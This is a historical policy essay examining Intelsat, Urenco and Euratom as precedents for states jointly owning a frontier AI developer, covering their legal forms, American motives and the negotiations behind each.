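# Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom as precedents for a multinational frontier AI consortium

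## The three ventures and the idea of an AI consortium

Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom are ventures through which groups of states took joint ownership or control of a strategic technology. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Urenco, founded in 1970, enriches uranium for nuclear power stations and has British, Dutch and German shareholders. Six states signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. Euratom runs joint research, inspects nuclear material and has an agency with the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear fuel.

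Some writers on AI policy now suggest that several states should build and own the most capable AI systems together. Most of them have used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, argues that a commercial venture is the closer match because people will probably use advanced AI mainly for business. If so, it is worth examining what Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom each did and what each depended on.

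### What the technologies consist of

In a satellite communications system, an earth station, which is a large antenna with its electronics, sends a signal up to a satellite. The satellite amplifies the signal and sends it down to a second earth station, which passes it into a national telephone or television network. The founding agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), defines the "space segment" as the satellites and the equipment for tracking and commanding them, but not the earth stations. A satellite in synchronous orbit turns with the earth, staying above one point on the equator, so a fixed antenna can remain pointed at it. Lower satellites move across the sky, so a system needs more of them and, according to Forethought, much more expensive earth stations. Launchers,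 the rockets that put satellites in orbit, have the most obvious military use, since a similar rocket can carry a nuclear warhead.

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors need around 3%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel*. Weapons typically need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect many in a chain.

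An operator makes bomb material by enriching uranium further than reactor fuel requires, and engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. On the standard formula, if the waste still holds 0.3% uranium-235, turning natural uranium into one kilogram at 90% takes about 193 units. About 114 of those units, close to three-fifths, go into reaching 3%, roughly the level used in reactor fuel. A country that can make reactor fuel can therefore do most of the enrichment work for a weapon. *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States* (Levin and Blumkin, 1977) reports that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China all built their first enrichment plants for military purposes.

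Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running a program that processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's output improves. Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power to run them, and the developer needs more compute each time somebody uses the finished model. Frontier AI resembles uranium enrichment in needing expensive plant, but its product can be copied. Weights are computer files, so anyone who copies them has the model and the owner still has it too, whereas enriched uranium taken from a store is no longer there, and a satellite can occupy only one orbit.

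### What one state held beforehand

Before Intelsat, the United States had the means to build a satellite system alone. Forethought describes a substantial American lead in communications satellites and a US government monopoly on launchers. None of America's partners in 1964 could yet put a satellite into orbit on its own, but the monopoly was not worldwide, because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957.

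Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom. The United States was not a member but had much of what the members wanted, namely enriched uranium and experience in making and using it. The US government's enrichment enterprise dominated supply to the Western world until the mid-1970s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The founders allowed for this dependence in the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957), available from the CVCE archive. Article 52 forbids the common fuel agency to discriminate between users based on how they plan to use the material, unless that use is unlawful or would breach conditions set by a supplier outside the Community.

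Urenco pooled three national programmes rather than sharing technology that one state alone possessed. Tony Benn, the British Minister of Technology, announced the venture to the House of Commons in December 1969. In a joint statement reproduced in Hansard (1969), the governments of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands said that each country had developed the centrifuge independently and had reached the point of industrial use. The dominant state, the United States, was outside the venture. Its plants used an older method, gaseous diffusion, and Benn expected the centrifuge to be cheaper and the venture to compete with the American price. The United States was still well ahead seven years later, when Levin and Blumkin found that it and the Soviet Union met all current world demand for enrichment services, with the United States "the larger supplier by far".

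The United States, the leading state in each case, therefore had a different role in each venture. It was the largest owner of Intelsat, a supplier and sponsor to Euratom, and a competitor to Urenco. To judge what a precedent offers them, the founders of an AI consortium first need to ask which of these roles the United States would take.

### Three legal forms

Intelsat was based on two agreements. Governments signed the first, a treaty. Each government then either signed the second itself or designated a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. The signatory to the second agreement paid the contributions and held the investment. A state could take part through its postal administration or a private company, and its domestic law governed its relations with that body. Under the interim arrangements of 1964, Intelsat was a joint venture without legal personality. The signatories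 owned the space segment in undivided shares, so each held a percentage of the whole rather than individual satellites. A committee of their representatives made the decisions. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a privately owned American company, managed the system. It was established in February 1963 under a 1962 Act of Congress (COMSAT, 1978).

The definitive arrangements of 1971 kept the pair of agreements but made Intelsat itself the owner of the satellites. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) makes Intelsat a legal person that can make contracts, hold property and go to court. Each signatory's investment share is based on its use of the system. An assembly of governments, a meeting of signatories, a board and an executive share the work of running the organization.

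Urenco is a company that operates under a treaty between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The Treaty of Almelo, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), obliges the three states to promote joint industrial enterprises and entitles each state, or a commercial body it nominates, to an equal interest. The original plan had two such enterprises, one based in Britain to own and run the plants and one based in Germany to design and build them. Urenco is an English private limited company. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of it, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third, according to Urenco's *Governance*.

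A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises Urenco. As Urenco says, the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. But it approves the sites of major installations and decides on exports of equipment and transfers of know-how outside the three countries, so the governments kept the decisions that affect who else might get the technology. The treaty obliges the enterprises to carry out the committee's directives.

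Euratom is a community whose public institutions are an assembly, a council of member governments, a commission and a court. Its fuel body, the Supply Agency, has its own legal personality, finances and share capital, but the Commission appoints its director-general, issues directives to it and can veto its decisions. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) keeps that arrangement. Unlike the other two ventures, Euratom imposes obligations on firms it doesn't own. The 1957 treaty requires producers in the member states, with some exceptions, to offer their ores and nuclear materials to the Agency before using, transferring or storing them. It also lets the Council create "Joint Enterprises", companies with legal personality for projects of outstanding importance, so Euratom could include a venture structured somewhat like Urenco.

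The ventures' forms can change. After Intelsat became a private company in 2001, the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) kept an intergovernmental body to ensure that the company fulfils a set of "Core Principles". Intelsat had changed from an organisation that owned satellites into something closer to Urenco's model, in which a company does the work and governments oversee it.

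In no case did the members pool a whole industry. The table sets out where they drew the line.

| Venture | What members pooled | What stayed national or private | Where the leading state stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Satellites and the equipment to track and control them; technical information from the joint work | Earth stations; launchers; military satellite systems; traffic and revenue agreements between carriers | Inside, as largest owner |
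| Urenco | Commercial centrifuge enrichment: plants, the making of centrifuges, research and development | Power stations; other enrichment methods, such as West Germany's separation nozzle | Outside, as competitor |
| Euratom | Contracting for nuclear fuel; property rights in special fissionable materials; a research centre and programme; safeguards | Power stations; national research programmes; investment decisions, on which the Commission could only comment | Outside, as supplier and sponsor |

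The main dates overlap more than separate histories of the three would suggest.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Six states sign the Euratom Treaty in March; the Soviet Union launches Sputnik in October |
| 1958 | The United States launches SCORE, the first communications satellite |
| 1962 | Congress passes the Communications Satellite Act |
| 1964 | Intelsat begins under interim arrangements on 20 August |
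| 1965 | Intelsat's first satellite goes into orbit |
| 1969 | Intelsat reaches global coverage |
| 1970 | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands sign the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March |
| 1971 | The Treaty of Almelo takes effect in July; Intelsat's definitive arrangements open for signature in August |
| 1973 | The definitive arrangements take effect on 12 February |
| 1992 | The Treaty of Washington extends the Almelo conditions to the United States, before Urenco builds a plant there |
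| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |
| 2005 | The Treaty of Cardiff brings France under the Almelo principles for a joint venture in centrifuge technology |
| 2026 | Private companies, chiefly American, hold most frontier AI |

### Who holds frontier AI in 2026

No government has frontier AI in the way that Washington had enriched uranium. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI as the frontier in compute at the end of 2025. All five are American companies or divisions of them. Their ranking is uncertain. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead, but Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip). China is the main exception to American leadership. Epoch AI's *Our estimates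 of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the leading Chinese laboratories as competing globally with fewer resources.

The companies that build AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. States that bought either developer outright would get its weights, staff and rental contracts. Much of the world's AI compute would remain outside their control, because the five leading developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use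 most AI compute* (2026). Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their own national interest. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them.

The United States leads in AI through companies under its jurisdiction. Its position is weaker in another way than it was in satellites in 1964. Forethought points out that American developers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the advanced chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines for producing them, whereas the United States relied on no ally's technology for satellites.

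A multinational frontier AI consortium would be a venture in which several states, or companies they designate, jointly own a developer of frontier models under a treaty. It would train models itself rather than inspect the work of others. It could own the weights and rent compute, as OpenAI largely does, or own both. Its founders would also have to bring in companies that already have the technology. Under Intelsat's or Urenco's legal form, a government can name a private company as its participant. Under Euratom's, the companies would keep their owners but take on duties, and member states would have to accept a common authority over firms in their territory.

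### When a feature carries over

A feature of an older venture carries over to AI only if the condition that made it work also holds for AI. For example, Intelsat could leave earth stations to its members because a station is of little use without a satellite to relay its signals, and because the interim agreement shut out any station the governing committee had not approved. An AI consortium could likewise leave data centres to its members, provided the consortium keeps the weights and members only send requests to the model. Once a member runs the weights on machines it fully controls, it can copy them, and then it needs the consortium only for the next model.

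This is a stricter standard than researchers usually apply to historical comparisons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, developed in large part by private actors, and advancing quickly on an uncertain course. Hatz replies that the two technologies need not be much alike for a comparison to supply concepts, identify past failures to avoid or make an ambitious proposal thinkable. That seems right, but Hatz also grants that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and copying a clause from the Treaty of Almelo into an AI treaty would be a direct transfer.

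The three ventures also can't give a success rate, because they were chosen from those that came into existence. Failed attempts seldom produce a treaty. Levin and Blumkin mention years of intermittent talks on joint enrichment between Japan and Australia, and between France and Canada, that had produced no agreement by 1977. They also describe Eurodif, a French-led consortium that did build a plant. Hatz recalls the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. A success rate would have to account for all of these cases and others that nobody recorded, and it would require an agreed definition of success. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding and passed into private hands in 2001, and historians could disagree about whether that meant it had finished its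 job or been abandoned.

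## Getting the leading state to share: the founding of Intelsat

In February 1964 American officials went to Rome to discuss satellites with Canada and a conference of 22 European governments. In their position paper, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they noted that only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites, and that Europe would need "several years at best" to launch one on its own rockets. They had still come to explore how other countries might own part of the system. Their government had promised shared ownership three years earlier, before working out what that would involve.

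### From a presidential promise to a private company

Under President Eisenhower, the US government treated communications satellites as an extension of the telephone business. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the president, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984) that the budget Kennedy inherited in 1961 had no money for research on these satellites. Eisenhower's officials had instead arranged for a private company to invest $10 million, fairly clearly meaning AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In March 1961, Welsh recommended that the government pay for the research itself.

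After Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. According to Forethought, Vice-President Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. In June, Kennedy asked Johnson for a communications policy that would also serve other countries, especially "newly developing nations" (Kennedy, *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications*, 1961).

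Nobody had yet decided who would own the system. Forethought reports that the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it expected legislation for a public one to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership so it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department wanted it because it feared a private monopoly. NASA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated telephone companies, recommended that only communications carriers such as AT&T own shares. Welsh's drafting group dropped government ownership, partly because he was sure Congress would reject it.

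The bill that went to Congress in February 1962 proposed a private company with voting shares for the public and non-voting shares for the carriers. Kennedy's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962) called the system "a government-created monopoly" and argued that Congress could not in good conscience reserve it for a few existing firms. Senator Robert Kerr's rival bill offered shares only to carriers, at a million dollars each, which Welsh thought would give AT&T control of the system. Congress settled on dividing the stock equally between the carriers and the public. The carriers and the public shareholders each had six directors on Comsat's board, and the president appointed three more. Kerr had proposed the presidential directors, and Welsh testified against them because they left it unclear whether Comsat was a private company.

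The bill passed by 354 to 9 in the House and 66 to 11 in the Senate, which Welsh remembered as an easy passage, although a small group of senators had held it up for weeks with a filibuster. One of their objections was that Comsat, rather than the State Department, would take the lead in dealing with foreign countries. William Gilbert Carter, then the only State Department official working full-time on international space communications, helped prepare the answer, he recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985). The answer was that the president could decide when a negotiation mattered enough for diplomats to run it. The Secretary of State testified to this, and friendly senators put it on record. Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August 1962. It committed Comsat to working with other countries, but Carter recalled that "there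 really was no plan at all" for how to do so.

### What Washington hoped to gain

The first motive was prestige. The Soviet Union led in most of the space race, but Welsh thought the United States was slightly ahead in communications satellites. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Johnson in April 1961 that such satellites held the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR". A system that other countries partly owned would also bring the United States more prestige than one it had imposed on them.

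American officials also wanted to reach developing countries, and whether they could do so depended on the orbit. AT&T favoured satellites at medium altitude. An earth station for such a system needs one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next, and perhaps a third as a spare, whereas a synchronous satellite requires only a single fixed antenna. Carter had come from the American foreign aid agency and believed that no developing country had enough telephone traffic to justify the cost of a medium-altitude station. He suspected that European telephone administrations liked the medium-altitude design because they wanted calls between north and south to keep passing through London and Paris.

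AT&T argued that a synchronous satellite was too far away for good telephone calls because the signal would take too long to travel up and back. During a radio conference in Geneva in 1963, American officials let delegates call their UN ambassadors in New York through an experimental synchronous satellite. Carter believed these calls decided the matter. They probably changed minds, but the American position paper for Rome, written months later, still scheduled the choice of orbit for September 1965.

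A third motive, according to Forethought, was to prevent AT&T from building its own system. AT&T had told its regulator in 1960 that it planned to build one. Most of the traffic was between the United States and Europe, so a company seeking profit had little reason to serve anyone else. This account is persuasive, though the Act only diluted the influence of AT&T and the other carriers, which received half of Comsat's stock.

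Historians disagree about how generous the United States was. Hugh Slotten, in his book on the origins of satellite communications, stresses the wish to win "hearts and minds" outside the West. Siddiqi (2025), reviewing the book in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, finds this too kind and suggests that the same events could show the United States offering postcolonial states small favours to obtain legal rules that would secure its own dominance. The early membership gives that view some support. Nineteen states had signed by the end of 1964, according to a note to Johnson's *Statement by the President Giving Highlights of His Report on Communications Satellites*, and none was in Africa or Latin America. Carter recalled that the American delegation, against European indifference, insisted on terms open enough for developing countries to join later, and that they began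 to do so within months. The United States seems to have wanted developing countries to join Intelsat but not to take part in negotiating its terms.

### Negotiating with the countries that had traffic

Britain and Canada asked for talks within weeks of the Act. Some American officials wanted to refuse because they had nothing to say, but Carter and others prevailed, and the three countries met in Washington at the end of October 1962. Carter then toured western Europe so that nobody would suspect a private arrangement with the British.

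Comsat and the American carriers preferred to bargain with each country separately, as telephone companies always had. The Europeans realised that separate talks would weaken their bargaining position, so they formed a conference and in March 1964 told the State Department that they were "determined to negotiate in common". One British diplomat called the political stake for Britain and France "enormous".

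The Americans kept the United Nations out of the talks because they expected a forum with one vote per country to get little done beyond debate. Forethought adds that they also feared deliberate Soviet delay. Instead they approached the countries whose traffic would make the system profitable, first western Europe and Canada, then Japan and Australia. According to Forethought, the United States insisted on including the three non-European countries as a counterweight to the European bloc.

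The United States proposed talks to the Soviet Union in February 1963, and the Soviets accepted a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June 1964 because, he wrote, negotiations with the Europeans should by then have advanced far enough for "the risks of Soviet participation" to be minimal. At the talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegation questioned American majority control. Chayes's team replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

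Both sides expected the American advantage to shrink. The American officials who prepared for the Rome talks thought that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. Forethought reports that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the means. They accepted American control for the time being in return for a promise to renegotiate. Carter thinks that splitting the deal into two agreements also helped, because foreign ministries could settle the political rules while telephone administrations and Comsat settled the operating terms.

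The State Department also had to manage Comsat, the American company. In 1964 its head, Leo Welch, refused to send his negotiator to London unless the negotiator led the delegation. Comsat was preparing to sell shares, and the State Department had been asked to comment on the document describing the risks to investors. Carter and his colleagues drafted a comment stating that Comsat was refusing to continue the talks and that there was therefore no prospect of an international system. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave in.

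Eighteen nations attended the final conference in Washington in July 1964, according to a note to Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Agreements for the Establishment*, and the first members signed on 20 August. Members contributed capital and paid charges for the capacity they used. In return they received:

- satellite service and a return on their capital;
- free access to inventions and technical data from the joint work;
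- the right to own and operate their own earth stations;
- contracts for their firms in proportion to their investment, but only where price and quality were competitive.

The last condition favoured American industry, which had the most experience. Carter estimated in 1985 that American firms had won about $4.2 billion of the $4.6 billion in contracts that Intelsat had awarded. Countries that did not join Intelsat could still use its satellites by leasing channels, as Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*.

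### How free the choice was

Forethought concludes that the United States chose to share without substantial pressure. The US had committed to sharing before consulting other countries, and it had the means to go ahead alone. Comsat raised $200 million from its stock sale, enough to pay for a whole system, and had ordered its first satellite before the agreements existed. Carter confirms that some officials wanted simply to build the system and let others use it.

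But the International Telecommunication Union, in which each member state has one vote, allocated radio frequencies, so the United States could not assign them to itself. American delegates had already struggled to persuade other countries to give up crowded frequencies at a conference in 1959, two years before Kennedy's promise. Before the Geneva conference of 1963, the Americans worried that the Europeans might delay an allocation while they caught up on technology. The Americans lobbied hard and obtained a large block of frequencies, which Siddiqi describes as ostensibly serving everybody but securing American interests. In his statement on the result, available from The American Presidency Project, Kennedy welcomed it as clearing the way for a global system.

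The United States may therefore have promised to share partly because it needed votes, though Kennedy did not give this reason in his letters of 1961 and 1962. The need for votes is a weaker explanation for the 1964 terms, because the United States had its frequencies by then.

Earth stations gave the Europeans more lasting leverage. A transatlantic telephone call needs equipment at both ends, and state telephone administrations controlled the European end. Carter called European traffic "absolutely vital" and thought the system would have had no economic future without European agreement. He was speaking two decades later, as an Intelsat employee. American officials were less emphatic at the time, describing some form of European participation as "desirable" for a commercially viable system. They also observed that leasing channels to the Europeans would be simpler than selling them a share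 and would give the Americans the most managerial control.

Foreign countries were willing to build earth stations without owning satellites. NASA reports that when the first Intelsat satellite was launched in April 1965, there were stations in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Brazil. Brazil had not signed the agreement by the end of 1964.

Forethought is right, then, that the United States chose to have co-owners. But it had much less choice about seeking foreign consent, as Forethought partly concedes when it calls some negotiation inevitable. Offering ownership was a quick way to get that consent, and it also helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union. The United States gave up little by making the offer, since it kept control of the early decisions and its firms did most of the work.

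### American motives in 2026

An American AI company can sell access to its model over the internet without a foreign government building an earth station or voting on frequencies. A government can ban the service, but the company loses only that market, and the model still works everywhere else. The United States listened to the Europeans in 1964 because it depended on their cooperation, whereas American AI companies largely do not depend on the countries where their customers are.

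Allies have leverage over the United States as suppliers, through the chipmaking firms in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes this leverage central to the case for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. By sharing, the United States could get priority access to advanced chips and persuade suppliers to expand production and promise not to supply its rivals. If it refused, allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to close their markets to American AI.

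Forethought admits that many of these threats are far from likely today. Suppliers that carried them out would also lose American sales. The United States already buys its chips, much as Europe could have leased satellite channels from it without getting any ownership. Forethought's plan also leaves Taiwan, home of the most important chipmaker, out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join, so Taiwan would start with no founder's share.

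Cost could become a stronger motive to share than it was for Intelsat. Comsat could afford the whole satellite system. Forethought projects that, if present trends continue, the largest AI training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which few companies or governments would want to pay alone. So far, however, private investors have paid for the leading American models.

Legitimacy is harder to judge. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that allies would more readily accept a project they helped to govern. Kennedy valued such acceptance because he was competing with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of other countries. The United States now has a rival in China, whose laboratories already compete for users abroad, but it can respond by selling American AI on good terms.

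The anti-monopoly motive is weaker for AI, because several American companies compete at the frontier. Congress also created Comsat before a commercial satellite business existed. Creating an AI equivalent would mean taking work away from companies that already have products, customers and shareholders, or persuading them to join.

President Trump's government has shown little sign of wanting to share. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). None of these measures gives another state a share or a vote. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it binds the companies less than the 1962 Act bound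 Comsat.

Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Refusing to slow down does not rule out sharing. Kennedy was also in a hurry, and his officials kept the negotiation small to save time. An AI consortium that worked alongside private developers might fit Trump's position, but Forethought's version would not, because its members would have to ban frontier training outside the project.

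Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly. They would then expect greater gains and accept much larger sacrifices, and allies afraid of losing all influence might make threats they would never make now. But the same belief would give American leaders more reason to keep the technology to themselves. In 1964 the United States could share satellites without sharing the rockets that launched them, but the weights of a frontier model are more like the rockets than the satellites.

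## Asking for restraint in return for access: US sponsorship of Euratom

In the 1950s the United States kept its enrichment technology to itself, much as it later kept its rockets out of Intelsat. It offered Euratom enriched uranium instead, along with loans and reactor designs. In return it wanted the six members to keep the material out of weapons and to submit to inspection. American officials also hoped, though no contract spelled this out, that a Europe occupied with civil nuclear power would be less inclined to build bombs.

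### Holding West Germany in the West

The idea of a nuclear community came mainly from Jean Monnet, who had led the European Coal and Steel Community, and Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, reviewed the State Department's published record, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. He found no high-level American effort to promote the idea before the foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in June 1955.

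American leaders soon took it up. In November 1955 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that a united Western Europe would become a third great power bloc and in time draw the Soviet satellites towards it, and that the United States could then "sit back and relax somewhat". John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, argued in *Memorandum from John Foster Dulles to Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1956) that a common institution with powers of inspection would simplify control over military uses of atomic energy in all six countries and tie West Germany more firmly to its neighbours. He warned that the project might fail without concrete American support.

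Skogmar considers West Germany the most important of these concerns. Dulles feared that the wish for reunification might lead the West Germans to accept neutrality or even side with the East. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had already declared in 1954, as part of the settlement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. But he referred to the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its undertakings, and the treaty behind the declaration ran only until 1998.

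France was harder to restrain. Its parliament had rejected a European army in August 1954, after heavy American pressure to approve it, partly because influential Frenchmen thought the plan would rule out a French bomb. Monnet wanted every member of Euratom to give up nuclear weapons. The Americans agreed, but Monnet and the US ambassador in Paris advised Washington not to say so publicly. The ambassador thought any slim chance that France would renounce the bomb would disappear if opponents could call the idea an American project. In May 1956 Dulles therefore told his embassies, for their own information, that he liked Spaak's proposal for a moratorium on making nuclear weapons, but that officially they were to leave the question to the Europeans.

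The French parliament endorsed Euratom in July 1956 by 332 votes to 181, after the government assured it that France's military nuclear programme would continue. In November Adenauer accepted that France could do research leading to a nuclear explosion within four years, and the negotiators later exempted defence activities from Euratom's inspections. The United States disliked this arrangement but did not make its help conditional on changing it.

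Dulles could put pressure on the Europeans because the United States was negotiating nuclear agreements with individual countries. He told them that a properly integrated community could expect far more than any of them would get alone. France and West Germany each worried that the other might get a separate deal. Skogmar finds that this pressure helped get German opponents of Euratom to accept it. It had less effect on France, because the United States so clearly wanted the community to succeed.

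### Fuel instead of an enrichment plant

France wanted an enrichment plant from Euratom above all, and thought it could not afford one alone. In December 1955 the State Department's office for European regional affairs proposed to help the Six build one. The common institution would run the plant, and a treaty with the United States would provide for inspection to ensure that the plant's product was used only for peaceful purposes. The office argued that no other offer would fundamentally influence the form of the community, because so much other nuclear information was now public.

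Dulles's special assistant for atomic energy objected to a European enrichment plant. The American plants had been built for weapons and were paying off their costs through the weapons programme, so they could probably sell enriched uranium for less than Europeans could make it. A European plant would also use enormous amounts of electricity, and Europe wanted nuclear power mainly because it was short of electricity. The plant might fall into Communist hands, and it would make the Europeans "independent of us". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, was equally opposed. But at a meeting in January 1956 one of its officials pointed out that if European integration was meant to bring atomic independence, the Europeans ought to have such a plant, though he added that this was perhaps exactly what American interests ruled out.

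Eisenhower settled the matter publicly on 22 February 1956 by offering 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for civil programmes abroad. In November the AEC published its export prices, which were low and matched what American customers paid. Some Europeans suspected that this was dumping and that prices would rise once they depended on the supply. Three experts whom the Six had asked to plan a nuclear power programme visited Washington early in 1957, and their report advised against a European enrichment plant for the time being.

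Skogmar concludes that the American offer made a European plant look like a waste of money. Price was probably not decisive by itself. The West Germans were already reluctant to pay for a plant while France kept the right to make nuclear weapons and they did not, and cheap American fuel gave them an economic argument for refusing. The Americans had kept their enrichment technology secret and prevented a plant under common control, but France then began a national enrichment project despite the expense. The plan favored by the State Department's regional office would arguably have given inspectors more to see, but it would also have taught West Germany how to enrich uranium.

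The United States could also offer a smaller inducement, uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, most of which it controlled by agreement with Belgium. According to Skogmar, who draws on the historian Jonathan Helmreich, a July 1956 amendment allowed Euratom to take over Belgium's rights and obligations. This had little effect on the negotiations because uranium was becoming plentiful.

### What the United States supplied

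The two sides set out a joint programme in May and June 1958 and signed a 25-year agreement on 8 November. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) contains these main terms:

| Part of the programme | Terms |
|---|---|
| Reactors | American types with a total capacity of about 1 million kilowatts by the end of 1963; two could follow by the end of 1965 |
| Construction | An estimated cost of no more than $350 million: about $215 million from European utilities and other European sources, and an American loan of up to $135 million |
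| Research | Ten years of joint work, with about $50 million from each side in the first five |
| Fuel | A net 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20% for power reactors |
| Financial risk | American guarantees on the cost and durability of fuel elements, and an American commitment to buy plutonium from the reactors for up to ten years |

The fuel promise was very large for its time. By June 1959 the United States had distributed only 286 kilograms of uranium-235 to foreign countries for peaceful use, according to the progress report enclosed with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. The agreement also strengthened Euratom's institutions, since Euratom received the loan, lent it on to the builders, and kept legal title to the fuel.

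The United States had a commercial reason to be generous. The Department of State Bulletin's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program* (1958) explains that conventional energy generally cost more in Europe, so nuclear power would become competitive there first. American manufacturers could gain experience with large reactors in Europe before there was much demand for them at home. They were also competing with British firms selling their own reactor.

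The programme soon ran into trouble. By May 1959 seven European utility groups had said they planned to propose reactors, enough to reach the target if all went ahead. But Lay's report also describes a glut of coal in Western Europe, new discoveries of oil, and natural gas in the Sahara, all of which made nuclear power less urgent. According to Skogmar, the programme "developed badly", partly because France under Charles de Gaulle did not want to depend on the United States for civil nuclear technology. Reactors of American design later spread through Europe anyway, mainly because utilities chose to buy them.

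### The quarrel over self-inspection

When the United States sold nuclear material to a single country, it normally kept the right to send its own inspectors. Monnet told the AEC's chairman in April 1956 that Euratom had to do its own inspecting. The State Department eventually agreed, over objections from the AEC.

The fiercest opponent was Sterling Cole, the American who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments had founded the IAEA in 1957, in part to inspect civil nuclear programmes around the world. Cole argued that letting Euratom inspect itself would undermine the agency's main task and set an impossible precedent. He thought other regions would soon demand the same treatment, for example through a "Latinatom".

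"Self-inspection" was a slightly unfair name for what Euratom wanted, because its inspectors would work for the Community's Commission. Neither a French plant nor the French government would be inspecting itself. Dulles had already argued that one large and responsible organisation would control nuclear material better than separate national arrangements. He required Euratom to have real authority over the fuel, through ownership or something as complete, so that it could make promises to the United States as a national government would. Cole's objection still had some force, because the six governments were allies that all wanted to keep receiving American fuel, and an outsider could not be sure that they would report one another.

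Under the agreement, the United States left the inspection of individual plants to Euratom but kept several ways to check the inspectorate's work. Euratom guaranteed that nobody would use American material or equipment, or anything produced with them, for a military purpose. Its inspectors were to have access at all times to the places, records and people they needed to see. An annex set out how the system had to work, and officials from both sides would visit each other frequently to compare methods. If the safeguards proved unsatisfactory, the United States could end its cooperation, including the supply of fuel.

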